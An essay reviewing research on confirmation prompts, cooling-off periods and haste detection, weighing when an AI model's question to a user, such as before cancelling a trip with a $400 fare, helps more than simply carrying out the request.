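Many people who open an app out of habit may need only an easy way to stop, not an argument against opening it. A confirmation step that makes "no" as prominent as "yes" could give them one without telling them to think carefully. A less flattering explanation for why people stop is that they take whichever option the screen makes easy, and would do so even if they had a good reason to continue.

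The Danish Competition and Consumer Authority's *Disrupting Social Media Habits* (2025) describes a similar experiment with 269 teenagers. After two weeks of normal use, the researchers assigned each of them at random to one of three versions of one sec for four weeks:

| Version | What the teenager had to do | Change in daily time on social media |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Waiting | Wait six seconds, then confirm or back out | 36% less |
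| Planning | Say how long they meant to stay, then confirm or back out | 31% less |
| Reflection | Say why they were opening the app and how they felt | Negligible |

The comparison is unfair to reflection, which seems to fail again here, because the waiting and planning screens appeared on every visit and the reflection questions only on every fifth. Asking the questions every time might have made a difference, possibly just by annoying people more.

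Teenagers who had to wait six seconds to open social media opened it 59% less often but stayed 40% longer on each visit. They may have skipped visits they had no real reason for, or they may have saved up their scrolling to avoid the wait. People might similarly bundle five errands into one message to an assistant so that they only have to confirm once. The assistant would then be asking about more things at once, and the user would be paying less attention to each.

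The teenagers' satisfaction with social media didn't fall, even though someone who had been using it for three hours a day would have cut back by about an hour. This suggests that they didn't much miss the lost time. But their reported well-being and sense of control didn't improve. The waiting and planning groups went about 15 minutes longer between their last use at night and their first the next day, and the Danish Competition and Consumer Authority counts that time as potential sleep.

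Frederik Riedel, who developed one sec, worked on both studies, and all the participants had agreed to use the app. People who install an app to slow themselves down have asked for the pause, and the same six seconds might have a very different effect on a user who never wanted to wait.

### "Want to review this before posting?"

Someone writing something rude is more like the angry traveller than like someone who opens Instagram out of boredom. Katsaros, Yang and Fratamico (2021), in *Reconsidering Tweets*, tested a prompt on Twitter meant to catch people in a hot state. When someone tried to send a reply that software classed as offensive, a box showed them what they had written and let them edit it, delete it or send it anyway.

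The experiment lasted six weeks and included 219,052 users, half of whom never saw the prompt. Those who could see it sent 6.4% fewer offensive replies, an average of 5.8 each instead of 6.2. The two groups sent about the same number of replies overall, so the prompt doesn't seem to have discouraged people from taking part.

After seeing the box, users sent 69% of the replies unchanged, cancelled 9% and revised 22%. Revising often didn't make a reply less offensive. The researchers examined 100 of the revisions and found that 37 were milder than the original, three were worse and most of the others were equally offensive. In 18 of the equally offensive ones, the author had only disguised a swear word, for instance with asterisks.

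The researchers had also predicted that prompted users would delete fewer tweets afterwards, because they would post fewer that they regretted, but both groups deleted about 18 tweets each. Deletion is a crude measure of regret, since people delete tweets for many reasons and leave plenty of embarrassing ones up, and these totals cover every kind of tweet. But it was the only measure in the experiment that came close to showing whether users stood by what they had said.

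All three researchers worked for Twitter, and the experiment mainly measured a result the company wanted, a reduction in offensive content. A user who cancels a reply may have calmed down, which would be a reason for an assistant to ask about an angry message. But the user may instead have realised that Twitter was watching, in which case an assistant would have reason to word its question so that it doesn't sound like a telling-off.

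### Days instead of seconds

None of these pauses gave strong feelings much time to fade. Laws that make people wait several days for a gun come closer to testing the effect of a longer delay, though with far higher stakes. Imas and colleagues report that Luca, Malhotra and Poliquin (2017) found that waiting periods in American states reduced gun homicides by as much as 17%, or 750 deaths a year. *Achieving health equity in US suicides* quotes an estimate that these laws reduce gun suicides by 7% to 11%.

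Later estimates are much less encouraging. *State Policies Regulating Firearms and Changes in Firearm Mortality* estimates the effects of several kinds of gun law from the fifth year after they begin. For waiting periods, the central estimate is 2% fewer gun suicides, with a plausible range from 9% fewer to 6% more. For gun homicides, it is 1% fewer, with a range from 13% fewer to 14% more, and the estimated probability that waiting periods reduce them at all is 53%. For all gun deaths together, the central estimate is a 5% reduction, but the range also includes no effect.

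The evidence is probably stronger for suicides than for homicides. *Imperfect Synthetic Controls* cites a review that found "moderate evidence" of a reduction in gun suicides, and *Trends and Disparities in Non-fatal Firearm Injuries among Working-Age Adults* describes the evidence on homicides as limited.

Even a large effect from gun waiting periods wouldn't prove that buyers had calmed down. The delay also gives police time to check whether someone is buying for a person who can't legally own a gun, and some buyers may decide that a second trip to the shop isn't worth it. When a delay prevents a death, it may hardly matter which of these was the reason. The reason matters more when an assistant delays cancelling a user's holiday, because wearing the user down has no comparable benefit.

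Grossmann points out that compulsory waiting delays everyone who wants to act, however much they have thought about it, and so doesn't fit neatly into soft paternalism. A user who has spent a month deciding to cancel gains nothing from waiting until nine, and may resent it.

Grossmann also studied the people who impose delays. In a survey experiment, American adults made rules for a player faced with 25 boxes. Each box the player opened was worth $20, but one box, picked at random, would wipe out all the winnings. The rule-makers could limit how many boxes the player opened, and some could also make the player wait a day before choosing.

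On average, the rule-makers expected players with more time to take fewer risks and so come a little closer to the choice the rule-makers thought best. But being able to impose a wait didn't lead them to relax their limits, and neither did imposing one. Designers of assistants could easily do the same by introducing confirmation steps as a gentle alternative to refusals and then keeping the refusals as well.

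### What happens if the user does nothing

A cooling-off period can come before an action or after it. A waiting period for guns delays the sale, so the buyer must still want the gun when the time is up. Laws on some consumer purchases, such as those from door-to-door sellers, let the sale go ahead and give the buyer a few days to cancel it.

The legal scholar Jeff Sovern has studied the right to cancel a purchase and found that consumers rarely use it. Most buyers may be happy with what they bought, but some probably don't know about the right, forget the deadline or are put off by the paperwork, so a low cancellation rate alone doesn't show how many are satisfied.

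For an assistant, the difference is what happens when the user doesn't reply. "I'll cancel at nine unless you tell me not to" and "I'll ask you again at nine" both delay the decision by eight hours. The first works like a right to cancel a purchase, which protects only people who remember to use it, so a user who oversleeps loses the trip. Under the second, which works like a waiting period for buying a gun, that user keeps the trip.

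A default also seems to have more influence on people in a hurry. The University of Illinois News Bureau describes four experiments on donations in which people were more likely to accept the default when they had little time to decide. With unlimited time, much of the effect disappeared, and in some cases it reversed. The assistant's choice of which button to preselect may therefore matter most for hurried users, the people a confirmation step is meant to protect.

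### When thinking makes a choice worse

Thinking more about a choice doesn't always improve it. In a 1991 experiment, Timothy Wilson and Jonathan Schooler had students taste and rate several strawberry jams. Some had to analyse why they liked or disliked each jam before rating it, and their ratings agreed less with those of expert tasters than the other students' ratings did. The usual explanation is that people asked for reasons come up with the ones that are easiest to put into words, such as how lumpy a jam is, and then adjust their opinion to fit.

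Expert ratings are a questionable way to judge which jam a student should like. A later experiment by Wilson and others avoided this problem by letting students choose a poster to take home and asking a few weeks later how satisfied they were with it. Those who had to explain their preferences were less satisfied. This is more worrying for an assistant that asks "Why do you want to cancel?" than for one that asks "Shall I go ahead?", because a user who has to give a reason may settle on one that sounds good at the time and then act on it.

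In 2006, Ap Dijksterhuis and colleagues reported that people made better choices about complicated purchases, such as cars with a dozen features to compare, after a few minutes of distraction by a puzzle than after thinking about the choice. They called this "deliberation without attention" and suggested that the unconscious mind had weighed the options. Larger attempts to repeat the finding did not find a reliable advantage. People may still have good reasons to sleep on a decision, since they will be less tired and perhaps less angry, but an assistant shouldn't delay a request in the hope that the user's unconscious will work on it.

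The right amount of thought probably depends on the task and the person. In *Not Too Long, Not Too Short* (2024), 100 people wrote short comments on an issue after different amounts of time to reflect. The researchers found that the best reflection time for this task was a matter of minutes, and that extra time mainly helped people who would otherwise have taken less than that. If the same is true of requests to AI assistants, a pause will help users who wrote their request hastily but do little for those who had already thought it through.

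### A chatbot that answers with questions

An assistant could also try to improve a choice by talking it through with the user. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which began as a unit of the British government, tested this in August 2025. Its report, *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), gives results from 3,793 adults in Britain and the United States who worked through scenarios designed to bring out common errors of judgement. One group had no help, a second could consult a chatbot if they wanted to, and a third had to send the chatbot at least one message before answering each question. A fourth group had to do the same, but their chatbot was instructed to ask questions instead of giving answers, such as "What feels like the most important part of this problem to you?"

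In one scenario, participants had booked a hotel room for a club meeting, and then a library offered them a better room for free. Some had already paid $300 for the hotel, while others had paid only a $30 deposit. Neither group could get the money back, so it shouldn't have affected their choice. Without a chatbot, people who had paid $300 were 29 percentage points more likely to stick with the hotel than people who had paid $30. Among those who had to consult the chatbot that gave answers, the gap shrank to 16 points. The chatbot that asked questions made no significant difference.

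Two other scenarios went much the same way:

| Scenario | Error | With no chatbot | With the chatbot that gave answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing a taxi route | Switching to a route that is late more often, after one piece of bad luck | 32 points more likely | 10 points more likely |
| Guessing how many babies are born daily in the US | Letting a random number influence the guess | Typical guess rises by about 24,000 | Typical guess rises by about 2,000 |

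The questioning chatbot had no clear effect on either error. It did seem to help with a moral dilemma about whether to kill one person to save five, where people who had used it answered two versions of the dilemma more consistently. The chatbot that gave answers made one error worse. When a magazine offered an extra subscription option whose only purpose was to make the most expensive one look like a bargain, the chatbot identified the trick but still recommended the expensive one.

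Both chatbots slowed people down. Participants typically took about six minutes with no chatbot and 9 minutes 48 seconds with the questioning chatbot. Only 65% of those who started with the questioning chatbot reached the end while still paying attention, compared with 94% of those who had no chatbot. The compulsory chatbot that gave answers took one second longer, and only 70% of its participants reached the end attentively, so the questions weren't the main problem. Having to exchange messages and wait up to ten seconds for each reply was enough to drive people away.

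These losses also weaken the results, because the people who finished differed from those who left. For example, they were younger and more often had above-average incomes. BIT calculates that in the worst case, several of the effects could shrink substantially or reverse. The participants were also answering survey questions about an imaginary situation, and someone with a real trip to cancel might be more patient or much less patient.

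If the findings hold up, a relevant fact helps more than an open-ended question when the user has overlooked something specific. But the hotel scenario also shows a problem with asking about the trip, "Cancelling forfeits $400. Shall I go ahead?" If the $400 is a fare the user has already paid and can't get back, it is gone whether or not they travel, and the reminder could push them into a holiday they no longer want. The reminder is still useful to someone who expects a refund. An assistant could help both users by saying, "You won't get the $400 fare back whether you go or not. Do you still want to cancel?" If the airline would instead charge a new $400 fee for cancelling, the user can still avoid it and should take it into account.

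Other researchers have built chatbots to help people reflect. In *Reflecti-Mate*, Tarvirdians, Chandrasegaran and colleagues (2026) recruited 128 people facing a major life decision, each of whom talked to one of two versions of a chatbot. One version kept track of what the person had neglected, such as their feelings or past experience, and asked about it. People rated this version better than the other at helping them reflect on every side of the decision. The researchers measured only these ratings and the language people used. Nobody made a decision during the study, so it can't show whether anyone went on to choose better.

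### Approving without reading

Most of these studies tested a pause that was new to participants, but an assistant that someone uses every day might ask for confirmation thousands of times a year. People respond less and less to anything that keeps happening without consequence, which psychologists call habituation.

In the Twitter experiment, users cancelled 11% of their offensive replies the first time they saw the prompt, and the share fell with each further prompt. People who often wrote offensive replies cancelled at the same rate as others on their first prompt, but became less responsive as they saw more. Katsaros and colleagues suggest that part of the decline came from users learning to reconsider before trying to post, so the replies that still triggered the prompt were the ones they really meant. Consistent with this, the prompted group went on to write fewer offensive replies.

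Studies of phone use give mixed results. *Active nudging towards digital well-being* used features built into iPhones to discourage heavy use and found that people's old habits began to return after a few days. But the effects on the Danish teenagers held steady for four weeks. *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App* also mentions MindPhone, an app that asks people about their intentions when they unlock their phones. It reduced habitual use over 14 days.

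One possible reason for the difference is that a delay doesn't depend on the user's attention. A six-second delay lasts six seconds even the thousandth time, but a user can answer a familiar question without reading it. If so, a confirmation step may make people think at first and later only slow them down. Someone who looked only at its effect on behaviour might believe it was still working.

If an assistant asks for confirmation 20 times a day, and the user would take back one request in 200 after thinking about it, the question would matter about once every ten days. By then, the user would have correctly answered "yes" 199 times and may be doing so without reading the question. Warnings about unsafe websites have long had this weakness, because people who have dismissed dozens of them without harm expect the next one to be harmless too. Programmers face a similar problem when a coding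 agent asks them to approve each command it runs.

Katsaros and colleagues recommend changing the wording and design of a prompt from time to time. That may regain some attention, but users can get used to the changes too, and a prompt that keeps changing to get noticed soon looks like an advertisement. Asking less often addresses the problem more directly. If an assistant never asks for confirmation about the heating or a restaurant table, a question about a $400 fare will stand out, especially if it begins with the amount and the flight instead of "Are you sure?"

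## Can an assistant tell how considered a request is?

An assistant that asks for confirmation only now and then has to choose when. It could go by the stakes, such as the size of a fee. It could also try to judge how much thought the user has given the request, and ask only when that seems to be very little. That would spare people who have already made up their minds, but the assistant can't observe their thinking directly. It has only the message, the time it arrived, whatever it remembers of earlier conversations, and perhaps the user's emails and files.

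### Reasons, conditions and earlier steps

Some messages show that the user has thought about the request. A user who writes "cancel the trip, I know we lose the $400, and tell the kennel we won't need Thursday" has noticed the cost and worked out one of the consequences. "Cancel it unless they'll give us a credit" includes a condition, so the user has considered at least one alternative. An angry person could write either message, but they would still have thought about the money.

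A user's earlier steps can reveal more about how considered a request is than its wording does. If the user asked about cancellation terms on Monday and refunds on Wednesday, a curt "cancel it" on Friday probably follows days of thought. Repetition also helps if something has changed in between. Five messages in two minutes may all come from the same burst of anger, but a user who makes a request at one in the morning and repeats it at lunchtime still wants it after a night's sleep. Even repetition over several days can mislead, because a user who quarrels with the same person every evening could send the same message three nights running and regret it each morning.

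When a request conflicts with a user's standing instruction, the conflict alone doesn't show which one the user thought about more. It is easier to interpret if the user mentions the standing instruction and gives a reason for breaking it.

These signs are fairly good evidence of thought. Their absence is much weaker evidence that a request wasn't thought through, because people don't usually explain themselves to software and may have done all their planning on paper or over the phone.

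### Swearing, typos and the hour

Signs of haste are less reliable than signs of thought. The nearest large test comes from deleted tweets. In *Analyzing Regrettable Communications on Twitter*, Bhattacharya, Ghosh and Ganguly (2022) followed more than 200,000 users for four weeks in 2015, during which the users deleted about 11% of their tweets. Human readers looked at 100 deleted tweets and 100 that had stayed up, and agreed that 16 of the deleted tweets and six of the others looked regrettable. For most deleted tweets, a stranger couldn't tell from the words why the user might have wanted to delete them.

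Deleted tweets contained more swearing, but they also showed signs of careful construction, so an assistant that treated well-made sentences as proof of careful thought would have misjudged many of them.

Zhou, Wang and Chen (2016), in *Tweet Properly*, found recognisably regrettable content in about 18% of the deleted tweets they examined. One example was "My sister is so childish oh my goodness", which many people would leave up. They concluded that regret varies from person to person, and built software that also used each user's posts and deletions from the previous month.

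Software that Bhattacharya and colleagues built to predict tweet deletions relied even more on the person, as facts about the user helped it more than anything in the tweet. It scored 0.78 on a scale where 1 means catching every deletion without a false alarm. Users who deleted tweets tended to be more extroverted and neurotic and less conscientious. An assistant that worked this way would keep questioning the same people, almost regardless of what they asked for.

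The time a message is sent is a similarly weak signal. A night nurse may be in the middle of a shift at 1 a.m., and a traveller's phone may show a different time from their body clock. A departure from the user's habits is more informative, such as a message at 3 a.m. from someone normally asleep by 11 p.m. Typing mistakes are also ambiguous, since they can come from alcohol, fury or typing on a moving bus.

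### Why a fast answer may be a certain one

The drift-diffusion model, psychologists' best-known model of quick choices, shows why response time is hard to interpret, even though it seems a more direct measure because thinking takes time.

*A practical introduction to using the drift diffusion model of decision-making* (Myers, Interian and Moustafa, 2022) describes a choice between two options as a gradual build-up of evidence. If someone is deciding whether to cancel a trip, the build-up can be drawn as a jagged line that starts midway between two boundaries, one for cancelling the trip and one for keeping it. Each new bit of evidence pushes the line towards one of the boundaries, with some randomness, and the person decides when the line reaches either one.

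Two features of the process matter most here. The drift rate, v, is the average speed at which evidence builds up, and it is high when one option is clearly better in the person's eyes. The boundary separation, a, is the distance between the boundaries, which represents how much evidence the person wants before deciding. A cautious person sets the boundaries far apart. If the line starts halfway between them and the randomness has a standard size of 1, then:

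Average decision time = (a ÷ 2v) × tanh(av ÷ 2)

Chance of choosing the option the evidence favours = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−av))

Here tanh is a mathematical function that rises from 0 towards 1 as av grows. A decision can therefore be fast because the evidence is strong or because the person asks for very little of it. Two people can take the same time for these opposite reasons:

| Person | Drift rate (v) | Boundary separation (a) | Average decision time | Chance of choosing the favoured option |
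| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Certain | 2 | 2 | 0.48 seconds | 98% |
| Hasty | 0.5 | 1.42 | 0.48 seconds | 67% |

The time a person takes to make a single choice isn't enough to tell these two apart. Researchers separate them by watching the same person make many similar choices, often 100 or more in a laboratory, and studying how the times and errors vary. An assistant can't do this with a user who cancels a particular trip only once.

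The two causes also occur together in everyday life. In *Response times in Ecological Momentary Assessment (EMA)*, Schneider, Hernandez and colleagues (2023) applied the model to 954 Americans who answered short surveys about their feelings up to six times a day for a week. As the researchers had predicted, people who were busy working processed the questions more slowly but also settled for less evidence. Slower processing lengthens the response time and settling for less evidence shortens it, so the time alone can hide both effects. Over the week, people processed the questions faster and became less cautious. A user who confirms requests faster every month might be changing in both ways too.

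*Rethinking fast and slow based on a critique of reaction-time reverse inference* (Krajbich, Bartling and colleagues, 2015) shows how easily the speed of a decision can mislead researchers about how considered it was. In the data it examines, 41 people chose repeatedly between $25 immediately and a larger sum later. Among the choices where the immediate money was quite attractive, people took 1.15 seconds on average to choose it and 1.26 seconds to choose to wait. This difference disappeared once the researchers accounted for how strongly each person preferred one option. Patient people were slower when they took the $25, and impatient people were slower when they waited, so the average difference did not show that taking the money was impulsive and waiting was thoughtful.

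Krajbich and colleagues then deliberately reversed a pattern of this kind by changing only the payoffs. They gave 175 people some money and asked how much of it they would put into a shared pot. When contributing was expensive, the faster half contributed 14% and the slower half 38%, so generosity looked like the product of careful thought. When it was cheap, the faster half contributed 70% and the slower half 58%, so generosity looked impulsive.

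In an experiment reported in *Biased sequential sampling underlies the effects of time pressure and delay*, people answered faster when they preferred one option more strongly, even under time pressure.

Slow answers aren't necessarily considered ones. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (2021) describes an experiment in which people who took longer on average chose less consistently. Perhaps they had no settled preference and the extra time didn't give them one.

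Comparing people only with themselves would remove some of the confusion. *ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method that uses response times to learn how strongly people prefer one thing to another. It ranks those times only within similar groups, such as one person's answers. In tests, it matched the accuracy of a standard method with 61% to 83% of the data. These tests used simulated response times, though, so they show that the method works if real people behave roughly as the simulation assumes.

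A more basic difficulty is that an assistant doesn't know when the user began deciding. In a laboratory, the choice begins when the options appear on a screen, but a message sent to an assistant at one in the morning may follow four seconds of thought or a month of it. The assistant could time the reply to a question it asked, such as whether to accept a fee, but a "yes" within a second could come from someone who already knew about the fee or from someone who hadn't read that far.

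### Chips, salad and the two selves

An assistant could learn what a user wants from what they do over several months, instead of judging each message. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022) explain how this can go wrong even when the designers want only to make users happy. They imagine a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. The host could conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest hopes someone will take it away. If the bowl had contained salad, refilling it would probably be fine.

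In one model, each user has an impulsive self that reacts to whatever is in front of it and a long-run self that thinks ahead. When someone watches videos, an appealing video makes the impulsive self go straight on to the next one. The long-run self can stop watching only when the impulsive self isn't interested.

Let s be the chance, after each video, that the long-run self still wants more, and let m be the chance that a video hooks the impulsive self. A video is worth v to the long-run self while it still wants more, and nothing afterwards. Watching one always uses up time worth W. For a user who opens the app, the averages are:

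Videos watched = 1 ÷ (1 − s) + m ÷ (1 − m)

Net value to the long-run self = (v − W) ÷ (1 − s) − mW ÷ (1 − m)

In each formula, the first part covers the videos the user wants and the second covers those they watch because they can't stop. If v is 3 and W is 1, three feeds might compare like this:

| Feed | s | m | Videos watched | Net value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Satisfying | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
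| Hard to put down | 0.5 | 0.75 | 5 | 1 |
| Harder still | 0.5 | 0.8 | 6 | 0 |

A company that counted videos watched would see no difference between the first two feeds and would prefer the third. If the company made the third feed any more compelling, the long-run self would expect to lose by opening the app and would stay away. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when a company can change only how compelling its content is, the version that keeps people watching longest gives them no net benefit.

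An assistant could make the same mistake. If a user often orders takeaway late at night and confirms the order nine times out of ten when asked, the assistant may conclude that they want these meals and stop asking. That could be right, but the user may have been just as impulsive when confirming the orders as when placing them.

In the model, the long-run self alone decides whether to open the app. This is another reason to take seriously the limits people set for themselves before they are tempted, as the phone users did. But the model assumes that the long-run self's preferences are the real ones. It can help explain why behaviour is ambiguous, but it can't show that someone like the woman who changed her mind about an epidural should have kept to her plan.

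### Asking people what they want

If a user's behaviour is ambiguous, an assistant could ask what they want, perhaps with a setting for when it should check with them. However, *Users Mispredict Their Own Preferences for AI Writing Assistance* (Lai, Buçinca and colleagues, 2026) found that people can misjudge their own preferences. The study used 16 imaginary work emails that differed in urgency, the effort a reply would take, the sender's importance and whether the request was routine. Fifty people who handled email at work each compared 15 pairs and picked the email they would rather have an AI system help them answer. They then ranked the four factors by importance.

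On average, participants ranked urgency first, but it had almost no relation to which emails were chosen most often. Effort was the strongest influence. The researchers then tried to predict the choices with three simple formulas. The one that weighted the four factors by what people said mattered predicted 57.7% of choices correctly, slightly worse than the one that weighted them equally, at 58.9%. The formula with weights based on people's behaviour did best, at 61.3%.

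The differences are small, and the behavioural weights had an advantage because they came from choices in the same study. Those choices were also about imaginary emails. Still, the mismatch over urgency is striking, and the participants' explanations suggest how it arose. About 20% of the explanations they gave on the spot for each choice mentioned urgency, compared with 66% when they looked back at the end. Lai and colleagues suggest that urgent emails are easier to remember, and that needing help with a deadline sounds more professional than wanting to avoid hard work.

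This doesn't mean assistants should stop asking questions. The participants were explaining what generally influences them, which is much harder than saying whether they want a particular trip cancelled. A setting such as "check with me when I'm being impulsive" relies on the kind of self-knowledge the participants lacked, but a user can choose "check with me before spending more than $100" without knowing why they overspend.

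The timing of the question matters too. Lyngs and colleagues note that the process of asking strongly affects what people say they want. Someone choosing settings on a calm afternoon may ask for more checks than they will tolerate at night, just as the office workers in Amsterdam promised to eat more fruit than they later ate.

Lai and colleagues recommend learning from behaviour instead, including which suggestions people accept and how long they deliberate. That makes sense when the aim is to predict what someone will choose. But an assistant could correctly predict every late-night takeaway a user orders, and know how long they deliberated over each one, without knowing whether they were glad to have ordered it.

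### Four days of screenshots

More detailed records might show why people do things. In *Behavior Latticing* (2026), Zhao, Yang and colleagues present Dawn, a system that takes screenshots of a person's computer over at least four days. AI models turn the screenshots into factual observations, group each day's observations into guesses about the person's motives, and combine the daily guesses into broader ones. For example, someone who switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts and abandons a half-written outline might enjoy setting up productivity systems more than using them.

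Nine participants rated statements about themselves on a scale from −3 to 3. They gave Dawn's statements an average of 1.17 for revealing something important about who they were, compared with −0.37 for statements from an existing system that mostly recorded facts. Dawn scored slightly lower for accuracy, at 1.30 compared with 1.72, though the difference could be due to chance. In a second test, 12 other people rated actions that an AI agent proposed for them. On a scale from 1 to 7, actions based on Dawn's guesses scored 4.60 for meeting their underlying needs, compared with 3.84 for actions based only on the task. One participant thought a therapist would have needed several meetings to reach one of Dawn's conclusions.

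These are small groups, and people readily accept plausible descriptions of their own character, which is partly why horoscopes are popular. Dawn also made mistakes that would matter when judging requests. It inferred that cooking with friends was getting in the way of one man's research, and he briefly wondered whether he had a problem. It observed another participant only during spring break, and she didn't recognise her usual self in its description.

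An assistant could understand someone's motives accurately and still not know how much thought they gave a particular message. Dawn might learn that a user tends to cancel plans when hurt. But to find out whether the user was hurt this evening, it would need to read their conversation with the person they quarrelled with, and that person never agreed to let an AI system read it.

Zhao and colleagues warn that others could use such systems for surveillance or persuasion. They obtained participants' consent, avoided saving screens from sensitive websites and chose AI services that promised to keep the data private or not to store it. A record of when someone is most impulsive would help an assistant protect that person, but it would be even more valuable to an advertiser, so a company selling a popular assistant would have strong commercial reasons to be less careful than the researchers were.

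Less intrusive signals can also reveal more than users expect. In 2016 Luca Giancardo and colleagues reported that the timing of people's key presses could help detect early Parkinson's disease. A company that collected typing patterns to look for anger might therefore end up holding medical information. The European Union's AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the ban can cover inferences from how a person types, but not from the words they write.

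### Most alarms would be false

Suppose an assistant had a fairly good detector anyway. Users would regret 5% of their requests, and the detector flags 80% of those and 10% of the rest. These figures are invented, but they show a problem that affects any search for something uncommon. Out of 1,000 requests:

| | User would regret it | User would stand by it | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Flagged | 40 | 95 | 135 |
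| Not flagged | 10 | 855 | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The user would stand by 95 of the 135 flagged requests, or about 70%. The detector flags a relatively small share of the requests that users stand by, but there are so many of them that its false alarms outnumber the 40 regrets it catches.

The flag is still informative, because it lowers the probability that the user would endorse the request from 95% to about 70%, while its absence raises that probability to nearly 99%. Whether a 30% chance of regret justifies a question depends on how much harm the request could do and how much the question would annoy the user. But an assistant that treated the flag as proof of haste would be wrong about 70% of the time.

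A detector can look much better in a test than in use. If researchers tested this one on equal numbers of regretted and unregretted requests, 89% of its flags would be correct. Research on deleted tweets has often used such balanced samples because software is easier to train on them. Bhattacharya and colleagues describe an early attempt that used a more natural mixture, in which users had deleted only 2.4 million of 75 million tweets. That attempt scored 0.27 on the scale where their own software scored 0.78, though it also used a simpler method.

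Designers could make a larger share of the flags correct by reducing false alarms, but they would have to cut the false alarm rate from 10% to about 4% to make even half of the flags correct. They could also use the detector only where regret is common. If users would regret 30% of the expensive cancellations they request straight after a quarrel, about 77% of the flags on those requests would be correct.

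Adding more signals helps less when they share a cause. A tired person writing late at night may make typing mistakes and use short sentences, so the hour, the mistakes and the short sentences are not independent evidence. A detector that counted each one in full would greatly overestimate the chance that the request was poorly considered.

### Who gets misread

An average false alarm rate can also hide large differences between people. An experienced programmer who types "delete the old logs" has written a complete instruction, and a longer one might mean they were less sure. Someone writing in their second language may leave out the polite phrases and explanations that a detector treats as signs of calm, or use a swear word without knowing how strong it sounds.

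When a user is disabled, the signals may reflect the disability more than how carefully the user considered the request. A tremor causes typing errors. Someone who types with a switch or their eyes may keep every message to two words because each letter takes effort, and speech recognition can make a careful speaker's request look careless. These users may also depend most on the assistant, so an unnecessary question burdens them more.

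If a user makes 20 requests a day and stands by nearly all of them, a false alarm rate of 10% means about two needless questions a day, and a rate of 30% means about six. A user who gets six might reasonably feel that the assistant doubts their judgement, which, according to Cornell, is what makes paternalism insulting. Adjusting the detector to each person would reduce these errors, but it would require a good deal of information about them, possibly including a disability they would rather not disclose.

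People who know what the detector looks for can also avoid being flagged. Once users discover that "I've thought carefully about this" prevents a question, some will add it to every request, and the phrase will no longer be evidence of careful thought. Fraudsters already coach their victims on how to answer a bank's security questions, and could easily coach them to sound calm. Users can have another AI system rewrite a furious message in a measured tone within seconds. Evidence that takes time to produce is harder to fake. For example, a user who asks on Monday and again on Thursday has had three days to think, however the requests are worded.

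### Seals, witnesses and a restaurant bill

Courts and legislators faced this problem long before AI assistants existed, because people make promises, sell land and disinherit their children in haste. Courts sometimes examine a person's state of mind, for instance when someone claims to have been too drunk to understand a contract. But for many serious decisions, the law relies on form, meaning the decision counts only if the person makes it in a particular way.

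In *Consideration and Form* (1941), the legal scholar Lon Fuller described three functions of such formalities. They provide evidence that a person made the promise, and they give people a recognised way to show that they intend it to be legally binding. They also have a cautionary function, because they make people stop before acting rashly. For example, he thought the solemnity of pressing a seal into wax encouraged a "circumspective frame of mind".

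Wills work in a similar way. In England, the Wills Act 1837 requires a will to be in writing and signed, with two witnesses present at the same time. Someone who decides at one in the morning to disinherit a son has to write the will and find two witnesses, which gives them some time to reconsider. If they go ahead, a court doesn't normally ask how long they thought about it. Even a spiteful will can be valid, provided that the person was mentally capable and nobody forced or deceived them. The Act lets soldiers on active service, who may have no time for formalities, make a will by word of mouth.

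*Lucy v. Zehmer* (1954) shows that the law judges intention by outward signs, and that meeting a legal formality can take little thought. In December 1952, W. O. Lucy visited A. H. Zehmer's restaurant in Virginia, and over drinks they discussed the sale of Zehmer's farm for $50,000. Zehmer wrote out an agreement on the back of a restaurant bill, and he and his wife signed it. He later said he had been drunk and joking, and had never meant to sell. Virginia's highest court held him to the agreement because of the intention he had expressed, whatever he had privately meant. The two men had discussed the terms for some time, Zehmer had rewritten the document so that his wife could sign too, and Lucy had good reason to think he was serious.

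An assistant shouldn't copy this rule directly. The court was partly protecting Lucy, who had relied on the agreement and begun arranging the money. An assistant told to "just cancel the whole trip" has no interest of its own to protect, so it loses nothing by checking whether the user is joking. The case also shows that a signature doesn't guarantee reflection, since writing on a restaurant bill is much less formal than pressing a seal into wax.

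A fixed confirmation step has clear advantages over guessing, though. GitHub, a website where programmers store code, asks anyone deleting a project to type its name first. The rule is the same for a calm expert and a furious beginner, so GitHub doesn't need to tell them apart. An assistant could similarly ask users to type the amount they are about to lose before it cancels anything expensive. It wouldn't need to read their messages, time their keystrokes or judge their character.

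A rule of this kind slows down people who have already made up their minds, as a compulsory wait does, and typing "$400" is harder for some users than for others. It would also miss a hasty message to a former partner, which costs nothing to send.

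## When does questioning a request serve the user better than obeying it?

In decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain, whether to question a request depends on how much money is at stake, how likely the user is to regret the request, and how much of a nuisance the question is. A rule that makes users type "$400" before an expensive cancellation uses only the first of these factors, and a haste detector uses only the second.

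### What a question is worth

Let q again be the chance that the user would stand by the request on reflection, B the benefit of carrying it out if they would, L the loss if they wouldn't, and c the cost of being asked, in time and irritation. If declining counts as zero, then:

Average value of acting = qB − (1 − q)L

Average value of asking = qB − c

The second formula assumes for now that the user always answers correctly, so the assistant never carries out a mistaken request. Both formulas contain qB, so asking beats acting when:

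c < (1 − q)L

The right-hand side is the average loss that the question prevents. Suppose there is a 95% chance that the user with the trip would stand by the cancellation, a mistake would cost $400, and answering a question takes attention worth $1. The question prevents an average loss of 0.05 × $400, or $20, so the assistant should ask.

Now suppose someone asks for a song with so little thought that there is only a 60% chance they would want it on reflection. Hearing the wrong song would bother them as much as losing 50 cents. Asking first would prevent an average loss of 20 cents (40% of 50 cents) but still cost $1, so the assistant should just play the song.

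Comparing these options with declining also requires a figure for B. If a wanted cancellation is worth $100 to the user after the fee, and a wanted song is worth 50 cents, the averages are:

| Request | Act | Ask | Decline |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Cancel the trip | $75 | $94 | $0 |
| Play the song | $0.10 | −$0.70 | $0 |

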